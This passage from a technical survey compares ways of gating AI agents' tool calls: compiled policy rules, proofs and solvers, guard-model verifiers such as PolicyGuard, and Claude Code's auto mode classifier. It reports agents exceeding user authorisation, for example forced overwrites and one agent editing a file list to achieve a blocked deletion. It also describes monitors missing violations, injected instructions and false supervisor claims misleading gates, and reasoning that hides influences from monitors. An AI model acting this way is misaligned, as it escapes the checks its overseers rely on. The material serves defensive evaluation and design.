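The percentages pool all five runs of the model, so one misreading can count several times. After NOMOS merged duplicates and dropped the minority candidates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. Yu and colleagues also tested a separate set of candidates without the checks, and 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules that would have gone into service could never function. When they switched off only the first check and kept the vote, the authentication deadlock survived. Voting removes odd results, but it doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake in most runs.

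Yu and colleagues repeated the airline extraction with a larger, frontier model, and it made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 candidate rules referred to an argument that the tool doesn't have. One of its finished rules required authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could be used, and would have blocked every call if the gate hadn't rechecked the rule when loading it.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports better results. One call to a model turned the same airline policy into 16 rules, which gave the expected verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. The one failure involved a rule that customers can't pay for flight changes with a travel certificate. On the benchmark's recorded conversations, the rules behaved exactly like a set that a person had audited. So the defect rates in the table probably depend a good deal on the model, the prompt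 and the format of the rules. The checks take milliseconds, so they are worth running even if defects are rare.

### Replaying the rules on recorded conversations

A rule can pass all of these checks and still contradict the policy. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS turned this into a rule that prohibits sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passes the checks because its condition and tool exist and the arguments match.

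Yu and colleagues catch this by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent worked without a gate. They feed each recorded call to the gate and count how many calls each pair of a rule and a tool would have refused in conversations where the agent completed the task correctly. A useful rule should rarely refuse calls in successful conversations, so they flag any pair that refuses more than 90% of them.

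The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. NOMOS had also attached the same condition to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. The condition makes sense for that tool, since a company may well want the bill settled before it restores the line. The remedy is to detach the rule from the payment request tool only, because deleting it entirely would also remove a correct restriction.

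The replay flagged none of the airline or retail rules, though it came close. In successful conversations, the confirmation rule would have refused 5 of 6 bookings, and the airline rules together would have refused 31 of 43 flight changes. Yu and colleagues attribute most of these refusals to second changes made on a single "yes", which the gate doesn't accept. A high refusal rate can therefore mean that the rule is wrong or that the ungated agent was careless, and a person has to look at the calls to tell which. The 90% threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, since Yu and colleagues chose it partly because the one bad rule they knew of had a refusal rate of 95.9%.

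The replay has limits that matter for the refund desk. It needs recordings of an agent that worked without the gate, so the retailer would first have to collect them in a test system. It can't test a rule for a tool that was never used in the recordings, which is why one airline rule, on issuing travel certificates, went untested. Account closures may be just as rare. A recording also continues as if the refused call had gone through, whereas a live agent would have asked the customer again. Within those limits, the test takes little effort and would find ordinary mistakes. For example, if the retailer's gate accepted only the word "yes" and half its customers wrote "go ahead", the replay would show the problem immediately.

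Recorded calls can also help to write the rules. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a compiler that uses a policy to write three things for each tool that changes the database: questions, a rule that combines the answers, and code for the tool. It then runs the code on logged calls and repairs what fails. The airline policy produced 86 questions for six tools, including whether a booking meets at least one condition for cancellation. A separate reviewer answers the questions before each call, so this design keeps some run-time judgment that NOMOS removes.

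### The effect on violations

To measure the gate's effect, Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of reference rules by hand, 16 for airline and 11 for retail, because using the gate's own rules would have guaranteed a good score. They applied the reference rules to conversations with and without the gate. The table shows the share of state-changing calls that broke a reference rule, under both readings of the confirmation clause.

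| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, one "yes" per change | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Airline, one "yes" for all announced changes | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Retail, one "yes" per change | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
| Retail, one "yes" for all announced changes | 13.6% | 5.3% |

The gate looks better under the strict reading, with a 26-fold reduction for airline and a 4.5-fold reduction for retail, compared with 14-fold and 2.6-fold under the looser reading. The choice of reading matters more for the share of conversations in which the agent completes the task and breaks no reference rule. For retail, this share rises from 41.0% to 47.8% under the strict reading. Under the looser reading it starts at 47.1%, and the gain is indistinguishable from noise. A retailer that accepts one "yes" for several changes would therefore get few extra conversations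 of this kind from these rules. The airline gain persists under both readings.

With the gate in place, the airline agent also made only a third as many changes, because the gate refused 226 attempts. The share of tasks it completed still rose, from 39.2% to 47.6%. The rise is within the margin of error for a single attempt but clearer when the agent has to succeed two to four times in a row. Blocking an unauthorised cancellation doesn't turn a success into a failure in this benchmark, because the cancellation would leave the database in the wrong state and fail the task. The retail agent made nearly the same number of changes with the gate as without it, and its completion rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, also within the margin of error.

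A second, larger model broke the airline rules in 86.9% of its changes. Under the same ten rules, that rate fell to 7.1%, although the model made only 28 changes in 250 conversations. Neither agent is close to the best of 2026, and a stronger agent has fewer violations for the rules to prevent.

Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 fall under two clauses that NOMOS never compiled into rules. One of these clauses governs which payment method may receive a refund, so the compiled retail rules have no counterpart to R3, arguably the most important line in the refund contract. NOMOS also failed to attach the confirmation rule to the tool that changes a customer's address. It found candidate rules in only 8 of the 12 retail policy sections and 6 of the 8 airline policy sections.

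The reference rules also lacked the same two retail clauses at first, and the gate's violation rate was 3.3%. An audit of 160 calls by another model found the omission, and adding the clauses raised the rate to 6.9%. The audit also found changes that broke clauses still missing from the reference rules. The figures in the table therefore measure compliance only with the encoded clauses, which don't cover the whole policy.

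### What the checks miss

The resolve pass checks one rule at a time, so it can't detect two rules that block each other. Suppose the retailer gives its agent a tool for printing return labels. One rule forbids a refund until the agent has issued a label. Another, written by the warehouse to stop people from shipping goods for free, forbids a label until the refund has gone through. Each rule passes because a tool can satisfy it, but together they block every refund that needs a return. Yu and colleagues constructed such a pair from their own list of conditions, and the gate loaded it without reporting an error.

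The checks also can't verify that a working rule matches its sentence in the policy. The airline policy lets basic economy passengers change their cabin while keeping their flights, but the same tool changes both cabins and flights, and the compiled rule blocks the tool. In the successful recorded conversations, the rule refused 15 calls, all of which were attempts to change only the cabin. At least four of those refusals were wrong.

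Comparing the rules with the hand-written set didn't expose this. The reference rules agreed with all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals in the airline recordings, because the person who wrote them had made the same mistake. (It also inflates the airline violation count a little, by 10 of the 234 calls.)

Other rules are too weak. For AgentDojo's travel tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote a policy that lets the agent create a calendar event only if the user asked for its title and participants. The compiled rule checks only that the user asked for some change. When one user asked the agent to send an email, the rule therefore allowed an attacker's hotel booking into the calendar. Another extraction from the same policy had produced a rule that would have blocked the booking, so the failure depended on which extraction was deployed.

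To find such errors, a person has to read each rule alongside the policy sentence it came from and ask what else the tool can do. This takes perhaps an hour for ten rules.

### Heavier machinery

Several other systems put their compiled rules through tests, proofs or solvers. These differ mainly in what they compare the rules with.

ToolGuard, by Zwerdling and colleagues (2025), checks rules against examples. As Yu and colleagues describe it, a model writes guard code for each tool, along with examples of calls that comply with the policy and calls that break it. The system turns the examples into tests and regenerates the code until it passes. Zwerdling and colleagues then score the result on 61 hand-written tests. Programmers normally check software by testing it this way, and it can find a wrong limit or a reversed condition that the resolve pass would miss. But the tests cover only the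 cases in the examples, so if no example has a basic economy passenger asking for a better cabin, a mistake in how the code handles that request will go undetected.

A proof covers every input, including those that nobody thought to test. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a model write a policy function in Python together with a contract of preconditions and postconditions. (The word "precondition" here has its programming sense, a fact that must hold before the function runs.) The system then lists ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It generates and runs unit tests. Last, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove

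`{C_pre} p {C_post}`

which means that if the preconditions hold when the function `p` starts, the postconditions hold when it ends. If the proof fails, the verifier's error goes back to the model, which revises the code or the contract.

For the refund agent, a postcondition might require that whenever the function returns "allow", the card is the one used to pay and the total is at most $200. A proof of this would rule out coding errors on any input, but not a misreading of the policy. If the model applies the $200 limit to each refund instead of each order, it will probably make that mistake in both the code and the contract, and the proof will succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a user checking that the generated constraints match what was meant.

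A second gap arises at run time, when a language model reads the conversation and fills in the function's arguments. If the model picks the wrong card number, the proven function checks the wrong card.

Miculicich and colleagues' results don't show how much the proof adds. On a benchmark of attacks on agents, the generated policy alone cut the average attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and later stages brought it to zero before formal verification was added. A plain guard model given the same information also blocked every attack, but the agent then completed 40.2% of its tasks, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard. The benchmark may be too easy to show a proof's benefit.

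In *interwhen* (2026), a model similarly writes a specification from the policy and then a checker in the proof language Lean, with a proof that the two agree. One of its simpler generated checkers is ordinary code that runs before the agent cancels an order and tests whether the refund goes to a permitted payment method. The Lean proof has the same weakness as VeriGuard's proof, because a model wrote the specification.

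Policies written in Cedar can use the language's existing tools. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) has a model draft Cedar policies from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and sends each draft to two critics. One is deterministic and, according to Yu and colleagues, runs Cedar's analyzer, which finds rules that have no effect and rules that conflict. An analyzer can compare rules with each other, which the resolve pass mostly doesn't do. The other critic is a language model that judges whether the policy captures the meaning of the instructions.

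*AutoCedar* (2026) separates the two problems more clearly. Before any policy is written, it derives a formal target from requirements that people have reviewed. It then returns each failed check to the model with a counterexample until the policy meets the target. When given finished targets for 221 tasks, it met all of them. In a test of how well it captured what people intended, its policy was equivalent to the correct one in 89.0% of 200 cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. Meeting a formal target now seems to be the easy part, and most of the remaining errors probably come from choosing the wrong target.

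Constraint solvers can find the deadlocks that NOMOS misses. A solver takes a set of logical formulas and either finds values that satisfy all of them or shows that there are none. *MANTRA* (2026) uses the solver Z3 while generating compliance tests for agents. It writes formulas for how the tools work and for the checks the policy implies. Z3 then searches for a sequence of calls, up to a fixed length, on which the two conflict, which shows the writer where to look. A similar search could check whether any sequence of calls ends in a refund for a returned item, and the label rules above would fail that check.

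*Soteria* (2026) checks the agent's plan instead of the policy. Before the agent acts, the Dafny verifier must show that every call meets its tool's preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck at any step, and that every possible execution complies with the policy. This catches deadlocks before they affect a customer, but it only works for agents that commit to a plan in advance, and a refund agent usually learns what it has to do from the customer's next message.

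According to Yu and colleagues, Winston and colleagues (2026) translate policies into constraints with a model's help and a person's guidance, then use a solver to decide whether to allow each call. The solver gives exact verdicts for constraints that interact in complicated ways, but it has to run each time the agent acts.

FORGE gives a different kind of guarantee, which concerns the history behind a call. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write policies in Datalog, a logic language from database research, and record which messages and tool results may have influenced each event. Their rules can follow this influence through any number of steps:

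```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on something tainted. Suppose a customer's attachment contains hidden instructions, the agent copies part of it into an order note, and another agent reads the note the next day and proposes a refund. If FORGE has recorded both steps, the refund is tainted, and another rule can block it. NOMOS's conditions have no general way to express this kind of dependency. FORGE is designed to err on the side of too many connections, so at a desk where every customer message counts as untrusted, nearly every refund would be tainted.

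FORGE guarantees that an action denied by the Datalog policy never executes, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts given to the policy are correct. This guarantee covers only the finished policy, and Palumbo and colleagues say that a model's translation of ordinary text into that policy carries no formal guarantee. They check that at least one rule covers each requirement and that the source text justifies each rule. The first check would have caught the missing refund clause in NOMOS's retail rules.

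The second condition is hard to meet when a fact comes from what a customer says. For example, some airline rules depend on the customer's reason for cancelling. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a rival system that uses a model as the gate, points out that an earlier version of FORGE used keyword lists to detect these reasons. Such lists fail when a customer words the reason differently, so even flawless logic may start from a false fact.

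Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-bench with three models that were near the frontier at the start of 2026. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had a small loss. The median decision took less than a millisecond, so FORGE adds almost no delay. Most of the effort is in writing the policy and recording the history correctly.

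### When a stronger guarantee is worth its price

The refund contract doesn't need most of this machinery. Its rules compare a few values with a few records, and a proof that the code correctly enforces "at most $200" adds little to a handful of tests. The retailer would do better to run the structural checks, replay some recorded conversations, and have a manager read the rules next to the policy. *LEANGUARD* (2026) used a model to draft 45 rules for 43 tools and then corrected them by hand, which suggests that such reading remains practical for larger sets.

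Proofs and solvers are more useful where recordings can't help. Some actions are too rare to appear in a log and too harmful to learn from afterwards, such as erasing an account or changing a patient's medication. Attackers will also look for inputs that no test covers. Proofs and solvers also suit a large policy that several departments edit, because conflicts between rules multiply faster than people can find them by reading, and an analyzer can repeat its checks after every change. FORGE's approach is worth considering when several agents pass work to each other and the gate's decision depends on where a request came from.

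What a proof shows depends on who writes the property to prove. If a model writes both the rules and the property, a successful proof shows only that the model was consistent. If a model writes the rules but a person who knows the business writes the property, such as "no sequence of calls pays out more than the customer paid", the proof compares two independent readings of the policy and may well find a mistake. Writing that sentence takes a few minutes, but translating it into a form that a verifier accepts takes considerably longer.

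Some clauses won't compile by any of these methods. For policies that exist only as text, *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to judge the proposed call.

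## Using a model as the gate

The refund agent has three tools, each with a handful of arguments, so a fixed rule can check every value. A coding agent usually has a shell, a tool that runs any command the agent writes. To destroy a file, it can use the delete command, overwrite the file with nothing, or write a short Python script that does either. A rule against the delete command doesn't block the other methods, and a rule against Python would block much of the agent's legitimate work. A guard model can read the command and estimate what it will do.

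Other policies depend on what the user meant. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to "clean up my old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work in a code repository). Some deletions are what the programmer wanted and others destroy a colleague's work, but the commands look alike. Agents often guess what the user wants. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 2,208 versions of routine maintenance requests, most of them vague about the action, the target or both. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 55.8% to 67.8% changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary, depending on the agent and model.

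### A verifier that reads the whole conversation

PolicyGuard, which researchers in South Korea published in June 2026, is a guard model for customer service. When the agent proposes a tool call that changes something, the software holds the call and sends a second language model the company's policy, a checklist for that tool, and the conversation so far, including tool results. Calls that only read data skip the check. The second model marks each checklist item as met or not met and passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it also writes one to three sentences on what is missing, and the agent continues the conversation from there.

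Suppose the refund agent proposes the $64 refund before the customer has confirmed it. The verifier marks the login and card requirements as met and the confirmation requirement as not met. It returns an instruction to state the amount and the card and ask the customer to confirm. The customer replies "go ahead", and the agent's second attempt passes.

A language model writes the checklists from the policy, once for each company, and a model also reviews them. When PolicyGuard's developers compared the airline checklists with the policy by hand, they found that the checklists stated 34 of its 43 requirements exactly, stated eight partly, and omitted one. Five of the 48 checklist items were stricter than the policy. Models make much the same mistakes when they compile rules. To reduce the effect of these errors, PolicyGuard gives the verifier the original policy and treats the checklist as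 a guide. When the verifier had no policy text and had to follow the checklist, it blocked 60.1% of proposed changes, up from 44.1%.

*PolicyGuard* reports results on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, using the same model as both agent and verifier, and compares them with those of ToolGuard, the system of generated guard code. The table shows the share of 50 tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

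| Model | No gate | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Most of PolicyGuard's gain comes from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse. With PolicyGuard, all three agents got every one of these right in all four attempts. On the 26 tasks that required a change, successes stayed at 5 for GPT 5.4 and 6 for Gemini, and rose from 13 to 15 for Sonnet. ToolGuard did worse on these tasks with Sonnet and Gemini because it blocked too many legitimate changes.

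The airline results don't carry over well to the retail and telecom tasks, where PolicyGuard gained one task out of 114 in each domain. The developers ran those tasks only with GPT 5.4. This evidence gives a retailer little reason to expect much from PolicyGuard, at least with an agent that already refuses most of what it should.

The developers also tried having the agent check its own call against the same policy and checklist. This raised GPT 5.4's airline score by 4 points, compared with 12 for the separate verifier. Using a separate verifier therefore seems to help, though the test covered only one model and 50 tasks.

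The verifier can block valid actions and approve invalid ones. In one conversation, Gemini blocked a change after the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", because the reply wasn't literally "yes". The agent completed this task in all four attempts without the verifier, but only once with it. A model that can read ordinary English may still apply a checklist as rigidly as a badly written rule would. In another conversation, Sonnet's verifier accepted the agent's claim that a customer's gift card covered a fare difference. The card didn't cover it, and the payment failed only because the airline's software checked the balance itself.

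Customers can also mislead the verifier, even though it is instructed to trust facts from tool results and not from customers. The verifier got all 24 refusal tasks right when the simulated customers did not falsely claim that a supervisor had approved their request. When they did, GPT 5.4 handled 21 of the tasks correctly in every attempt with the verifier, compared with 18 without it.

The median check took between 7.9 seconds with GPT 5.4 and 19.2 seconds with Gemini. The gate lengthened the average task by 40% with GPT 5.4, 49% with Sonnet and 66% with Gemini, partly because a block leads to more conversation. Model fees rose by 7% to 21%. A smaller verifier brought GPT 5.4's task time nearly back to what it was without a gate, but cut the gain from 12 points to 6.

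#### Why a gate without the history must err

PolicyGuard's developers also give a mathematical argument for reading the conversation. Let A be the proposed call, H everything that happened before it, and Y = 1 if the call complies with the policy (otherwise Y = 0). Write p for the probability that Y = 1, given both H and A. A gate that sees only the call gives it a score g(A) between 0 and 1. If the error is the squared difference between Y and g(A), the lowest average error such a gate can reach is

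`E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]`

where E is the average and Var(p | A) is how much p varies among histories that end in the same call. Even a gate that sees the whole history can't avoid the term on the left. The term on the right is the penalty for not seeing the history.

Suppose the customer has confirmed the $64 kettle refund in half of the conversations that lead to that call. A gate that reads the conversation can tell whether the customer confirmed, so p is either 1 or 0 and the gate can avoid errors. Without the conversation, the gate can do no better than score every such call 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. If it has to answer yes or no, it will be wrong half the time, however good the model is.

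The argument is correct, but it is about what information the gate receives. It doesn't show that the gate has to be a model, because fixed rules can also use history. NOMOS records whether the customer has confirmed, and R5 in the refund contract adds up earlier refunds.

The developers classified the airline policy's 43 requirements and found that a gate that sees only the call cannot check 29 of them. By their labels, 10 of the 29 depend only on records that a tool can look up, such as whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. A fixed rule with access to the database could check those. A model has the advantage on the other 19, which depend on what people said to each other.

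The developers tested a version of PolicyGuard without a checklist, with everything the customer and the agent had said removed and only the tool calls and their results left. On tasks that required a change, the success rate fell from 26% to zero in 104 runs because the verifier could no longer find any confirmation in the dialogue.

### The auto mode classifier

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Its original default was to ask the user before running a command or changing a file, but users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped reading them closely. Auto mode, introduced in March 2026, gives most of these decisions to a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

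- **Tier 1** allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, along with anything the user has chosen to always allow. Auto mode suspends permissions that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one for all Python commands.
- **Tier 2** allows edits to files inside the project without a check, because the programmer can review and undo them through version control.
- **Tier 3** sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and tasks that the agent hands to other agents.

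The classifier works in two stages. The fast first stage outputs only whether to block the call, without reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Calls it allows go ahead. If it flags a call, the second stage reads the same material, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's own reasoning, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision.

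The classifier first works out what an action would really do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the contents of the script. It then compares the action with more than twenty block rules, which cover irreversible destruction, sending data outside, weakening security, using things the agent has no reason to trust, and interfering with other people's work. Next, it applies exceptions, such as one that lets the agent install software packages the project already lists.

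Last, the classifier checks whether the user authorised the action itself, not just the goal it serves. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job may belong to someone else. It should treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to start fixing. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way.

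Anthropic measured wrongful blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. To measure missed violations, it used 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded what the user authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data outside.

| | Wrongful blocks, 10,000 real calls | Missed violations, 52 real cases | Missed violations, 1,000 artificial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
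| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only the calls that the first stage flagged, so it can release calls but can't block any that the first stage allowed. It therefore reduces wrongful blocks but increases misses. If the same rates held at a desk with 5,000 legitimate refunds a day, the first stage alone would stop 425 of them, and the full pipeline would stop 20.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It amounts to about nine of the 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes harm that nobody noticed.

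In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous, such as deleting something or overwriting a shared history of changes, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a PR, or pull request, is a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier took this as permission for a forced overwrite that the user had never mentioned. In other cases, the classifier treated a user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

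Judging consent is hard for other guard models too, though some are much better at it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guard models on the same operation under different authorisations, where the right verdict may change even though the command doesn't. Of 24 pairs of such cases, the weakest model judged both cases correctly in 4 pairs and the best in 23.

#### Later changes and an independent test

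In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscriptions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also describes several changes to the classifier. It now receives information about whether a repository is public or private before the agent sends code there, and whether there is unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, have become "hard denies", which the user can't approve from within auto mode. The classifier still has to recognise these actions, but it no longer has to judge whether the user consented to them.

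Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% can't replace the earlier 17%, because these attacks are far more malicious than an agent's ordinary overreach, and the combined figure includes attacks used for tuning.

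*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test from April, before these changes, found that auto mode missed 81.0% of violations and wrongly blocked 19.8% of permitted actions, over 253 actions. These rates are much worse than Anthropic's figures from ordinary work, but the two aren't comparable because the test's 128 tasks deliberately place permitted and forbidden targets close together, such as two jobs with similar numbers and different owners.

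Part of the problem was that tier 2 let edits to project files through without a check, and 93 of the 253 actions were such edits. For example, when the command for deleting stored files wasn't available, the agent edited the file that listed them, with the same effect. This is a failure of complete mediation, and a better classifier wouldn't fix it. But the classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it checked, missing 70.3% of violations and wrongly blocking 31.9% of permitted actions.

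Other harm isn't visible in the command. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to deploy a project by running a particular program. The program also overwrites one of the user's source files. Auto mode, using another company's model as its classifier, allowed the command, which was what the user had asked for.

The remedy in *Shall We Approve?* is to run the command first in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and show the approving model a short report of what changed. With the report, the median approval took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without it, and model fees rose from $0.017 to $0.019 per task. Sandboxing works well for files and databases that software can copy, but it is less useful for a refund, because the harm happens at the bank and a trial run wouldn't show whether the customer deserved the money.

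### When a correct decision leads to a wrong one

A guard model that has a record of its earlier decisions can also be misled by them. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested 13 models small enough to run on a single graphics card. Each model decided on a series of requests, and one set of tasks involved refunds above an approval limit. In some series, the model correctly released a large refund that a manager had approved, then later received another large refund that nobody had approved. The models released the unapproved refund more often in these series than when the earlier refund had been an ordinary one.

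The effect was small enough to be chance in two of the models, but in the worst-affected model the share of series without a violation fell by roughly half. Nobody was attacking the models, and no earlier decision was wrong, so an auditor looking for the first mistake in the record would find only the violation itself.

The models seem to repeat their earlier decision instead of checking the new item's status. When Tian and colleagues wrote each item's status next to it, at least 87% of the effect disappeared in every model they tested. Having the same model reconsider each release without the history also helped in most cases, but the model then asked the user more often. Additional training removed nearly all the violations in the 11 models that received it.

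Most of these tests used small models with reasoning switched off, so they don't show how a large guard model would behave. Still, the pattern resembles the misses at Anthropic in which one earlier approval seemed to cover a later action. It also complicates PolicyGuard's argument for giving the gate the whole history. A verifier needs what the customer said about the current refund, but probably not how it decided the last one. For facts such as a manager's approval, the software should look up the current record and give it to the model, or leave the decision to a fixed rule.

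### Fixed rules and guard models compared

| | Fixed rules | Guard models |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Situations that someone has written a rule for, on facts the gate can look up | Any action or conversation the model can read, including ones nobody foresaw |
| **Cost** | More work to write and maintain, but almost no delay per call | Less work to start with, but often seconds and a fee per check |
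| **Consistency** | The same facts always produce the same verdict | The verdict can change with the wording, the history or the model |
| **Auditability** | A person can read the rule, replay the decision and test a change | The model can give reasons, but they may not be what determined the verdict |

The unsafe behavior a guard model can detect depends heavily on its training. *REPOLICY* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on whole records of agents' work, some of it unsafe. The researchers scored each model by F1, which combines the share of unsafe records it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. Llama Guard 4, which Meta designed to detect harmful text, scored 42.2 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model not trained specifically as a guard, scored 84.2, and a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task scored 88.2. So a model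 marketed as a guard may be a poor choice for checking tool calls.

A guard may also need to work out which policy applies, for instance if the retailer has separate policies for refunds, warranties and suspected fraud. Jiang and colleagues train their model to choose the policy before it judges the agent's behaviour. When they increased the number of policies from 10 to 50, the model's accuracy in choosing the right one fell from about 99% to 97%. A gate with fixed rules avoids this problem if each rule names the tool it applies to.

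Most designs use both fixed rules and a model as gates, and the effect depends on which can overrule the other. If a call needs approval from both, together they miss fewer violations than either alone, or at most the same number, but they also block every acceptable call that either one would block. If the model can release calls that a fixed rule has blocked, wrongful blocks fall and misses may rise, as happened between the two stages of auto mode.

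A gate that combines fixed rules with a model can block many legitimate actions if the model is badly chosen. *Parallax* (2026) describes a layered gate and tests it on 50 legitimate actions from software development. The fixed rules blocked none of them, but when a small classifier also checked every type of action, the gate blocked 18. The classifier caused 14 of these blocks because it was trained on attack text and mistook ordinary tool calls for attacks. By default, the gate sends the types of action that the classifier tends to misjudge to another evaluator that considers the context, and with this setting the gate blocked none of the 50.

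For the refund desk, the fixed rules should run first because they are quick and most of the contract consists of comparisons with records. A guard model could then check R2, which requires the customer to confirm this refund, because a fixed rule may misjudge whether "go ahead" does so. The model should not be able to release a call that another rule has blocked. If it misinterprets the customer's reply, a refund may go out without a proper confirmation, but R3 to R5 still limit where the money goes and how much the agent can pay without a manager.

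## Attaching an explanation to an action and checking it

R8 in the refund contract requires the agent to attach an explanation to every high-stakes call, such as a $900 refund, but doesn't specify what the explanation should contain. A sentence or two giving the agent's reasons is of little use to most of the people and programs that need an explanation, although it is the obvious choice and takes no effort to set up.

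### Who reads an explanation

The gate reads the explanation first, then has to allow, hold or block the call. It can compare an order number, an amount and a card with records, but a statement like "the customer has been very patient" gives it little to check.

If the gate holds the refund, a manager reads the explanation next and decides whether to approve the refund. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, say an approver should see the tool, the amount and the destination, the policy that applies, which checks passed, failed or couldn't be completed, and what each available choice will do. They also want the screen to separate facts the gate has verified from statements the agent made.

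An auditor may arrive months later, when the contract has changed and the retailer has replaced the model. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore asks for the versions of the policy, the model and the surrounding software, along with the agent's credentials and any overrides. The customer needs much less. The same paper would show an affected person only the action that concerns them, its claimed basis, the company responsible and how to get a remedy. (The law may require more.)

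If the gate blocks a call, the last reader is the agent that made it. Under R9, the agent receives the rule number and a description of what is missing. Zhu and Wang would give the agent less detail than the auditor gets, because an agent under an attacker's influence could use precise reasons to find a call that the gate allows.

A record with separate fields can suit all these readers in a way that a single paragraph of text can't, because the software can show each reader a different part of the record.

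### Why an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence

The bigger problem is that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. Many models write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what shaped the answer, but often it doesn't.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from eight families. They asked the models for a view on a contested matter, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and planted hints about the user's leanings. Some hints were in the user's message, and others, worded identically, were in the result of a tool call. The models took the hinted side in between 43% and 58% of their answers, depending on how the hint was delivered.

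The researchers then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the hint came from a tool result than when it came from a user message. The share of answers that followed a hint without recording the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results. Models were also less open about hints they had to infer from raw emails or browsing history than about a plain summary of the user's views.

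This is a problem for a refund desk, where an attacker's text would probably arrive in a tool result, such as a note on an order. The agent's reasoning is least likely to mention this kind of influence, which is the most important kind for the gate to detect.

Asking the model to be open doesn't reliably help. Gema and colleagues told models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in openness between the two channels narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, the main reason was that they became less open about hints in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning had small and inconsistent effects.

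The study is limited as evidence about gates because the models gave opinions instead of choosing tool calls, and another model judged what their reasoning disclosed. The study also measured whether a decision appeared in the reasoning, which isn't quite the same as whether the reasoning caused the answer.

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker, where a program can calculate a reasonable move for each hand. Wang asked separately whether the agent does what it says it will do and whether its decision follows from its reasons.

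Agents nearly always did what they said they would. When they had to state their decision in a fixed format, the stated decision differed from the actual move in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, depending on the model. When a program tried to extract the decision from ordinary prose, the apparent mismatch rate for two of the models rose to between 22% and 26%, mostly because the program picked the wrong phrase.

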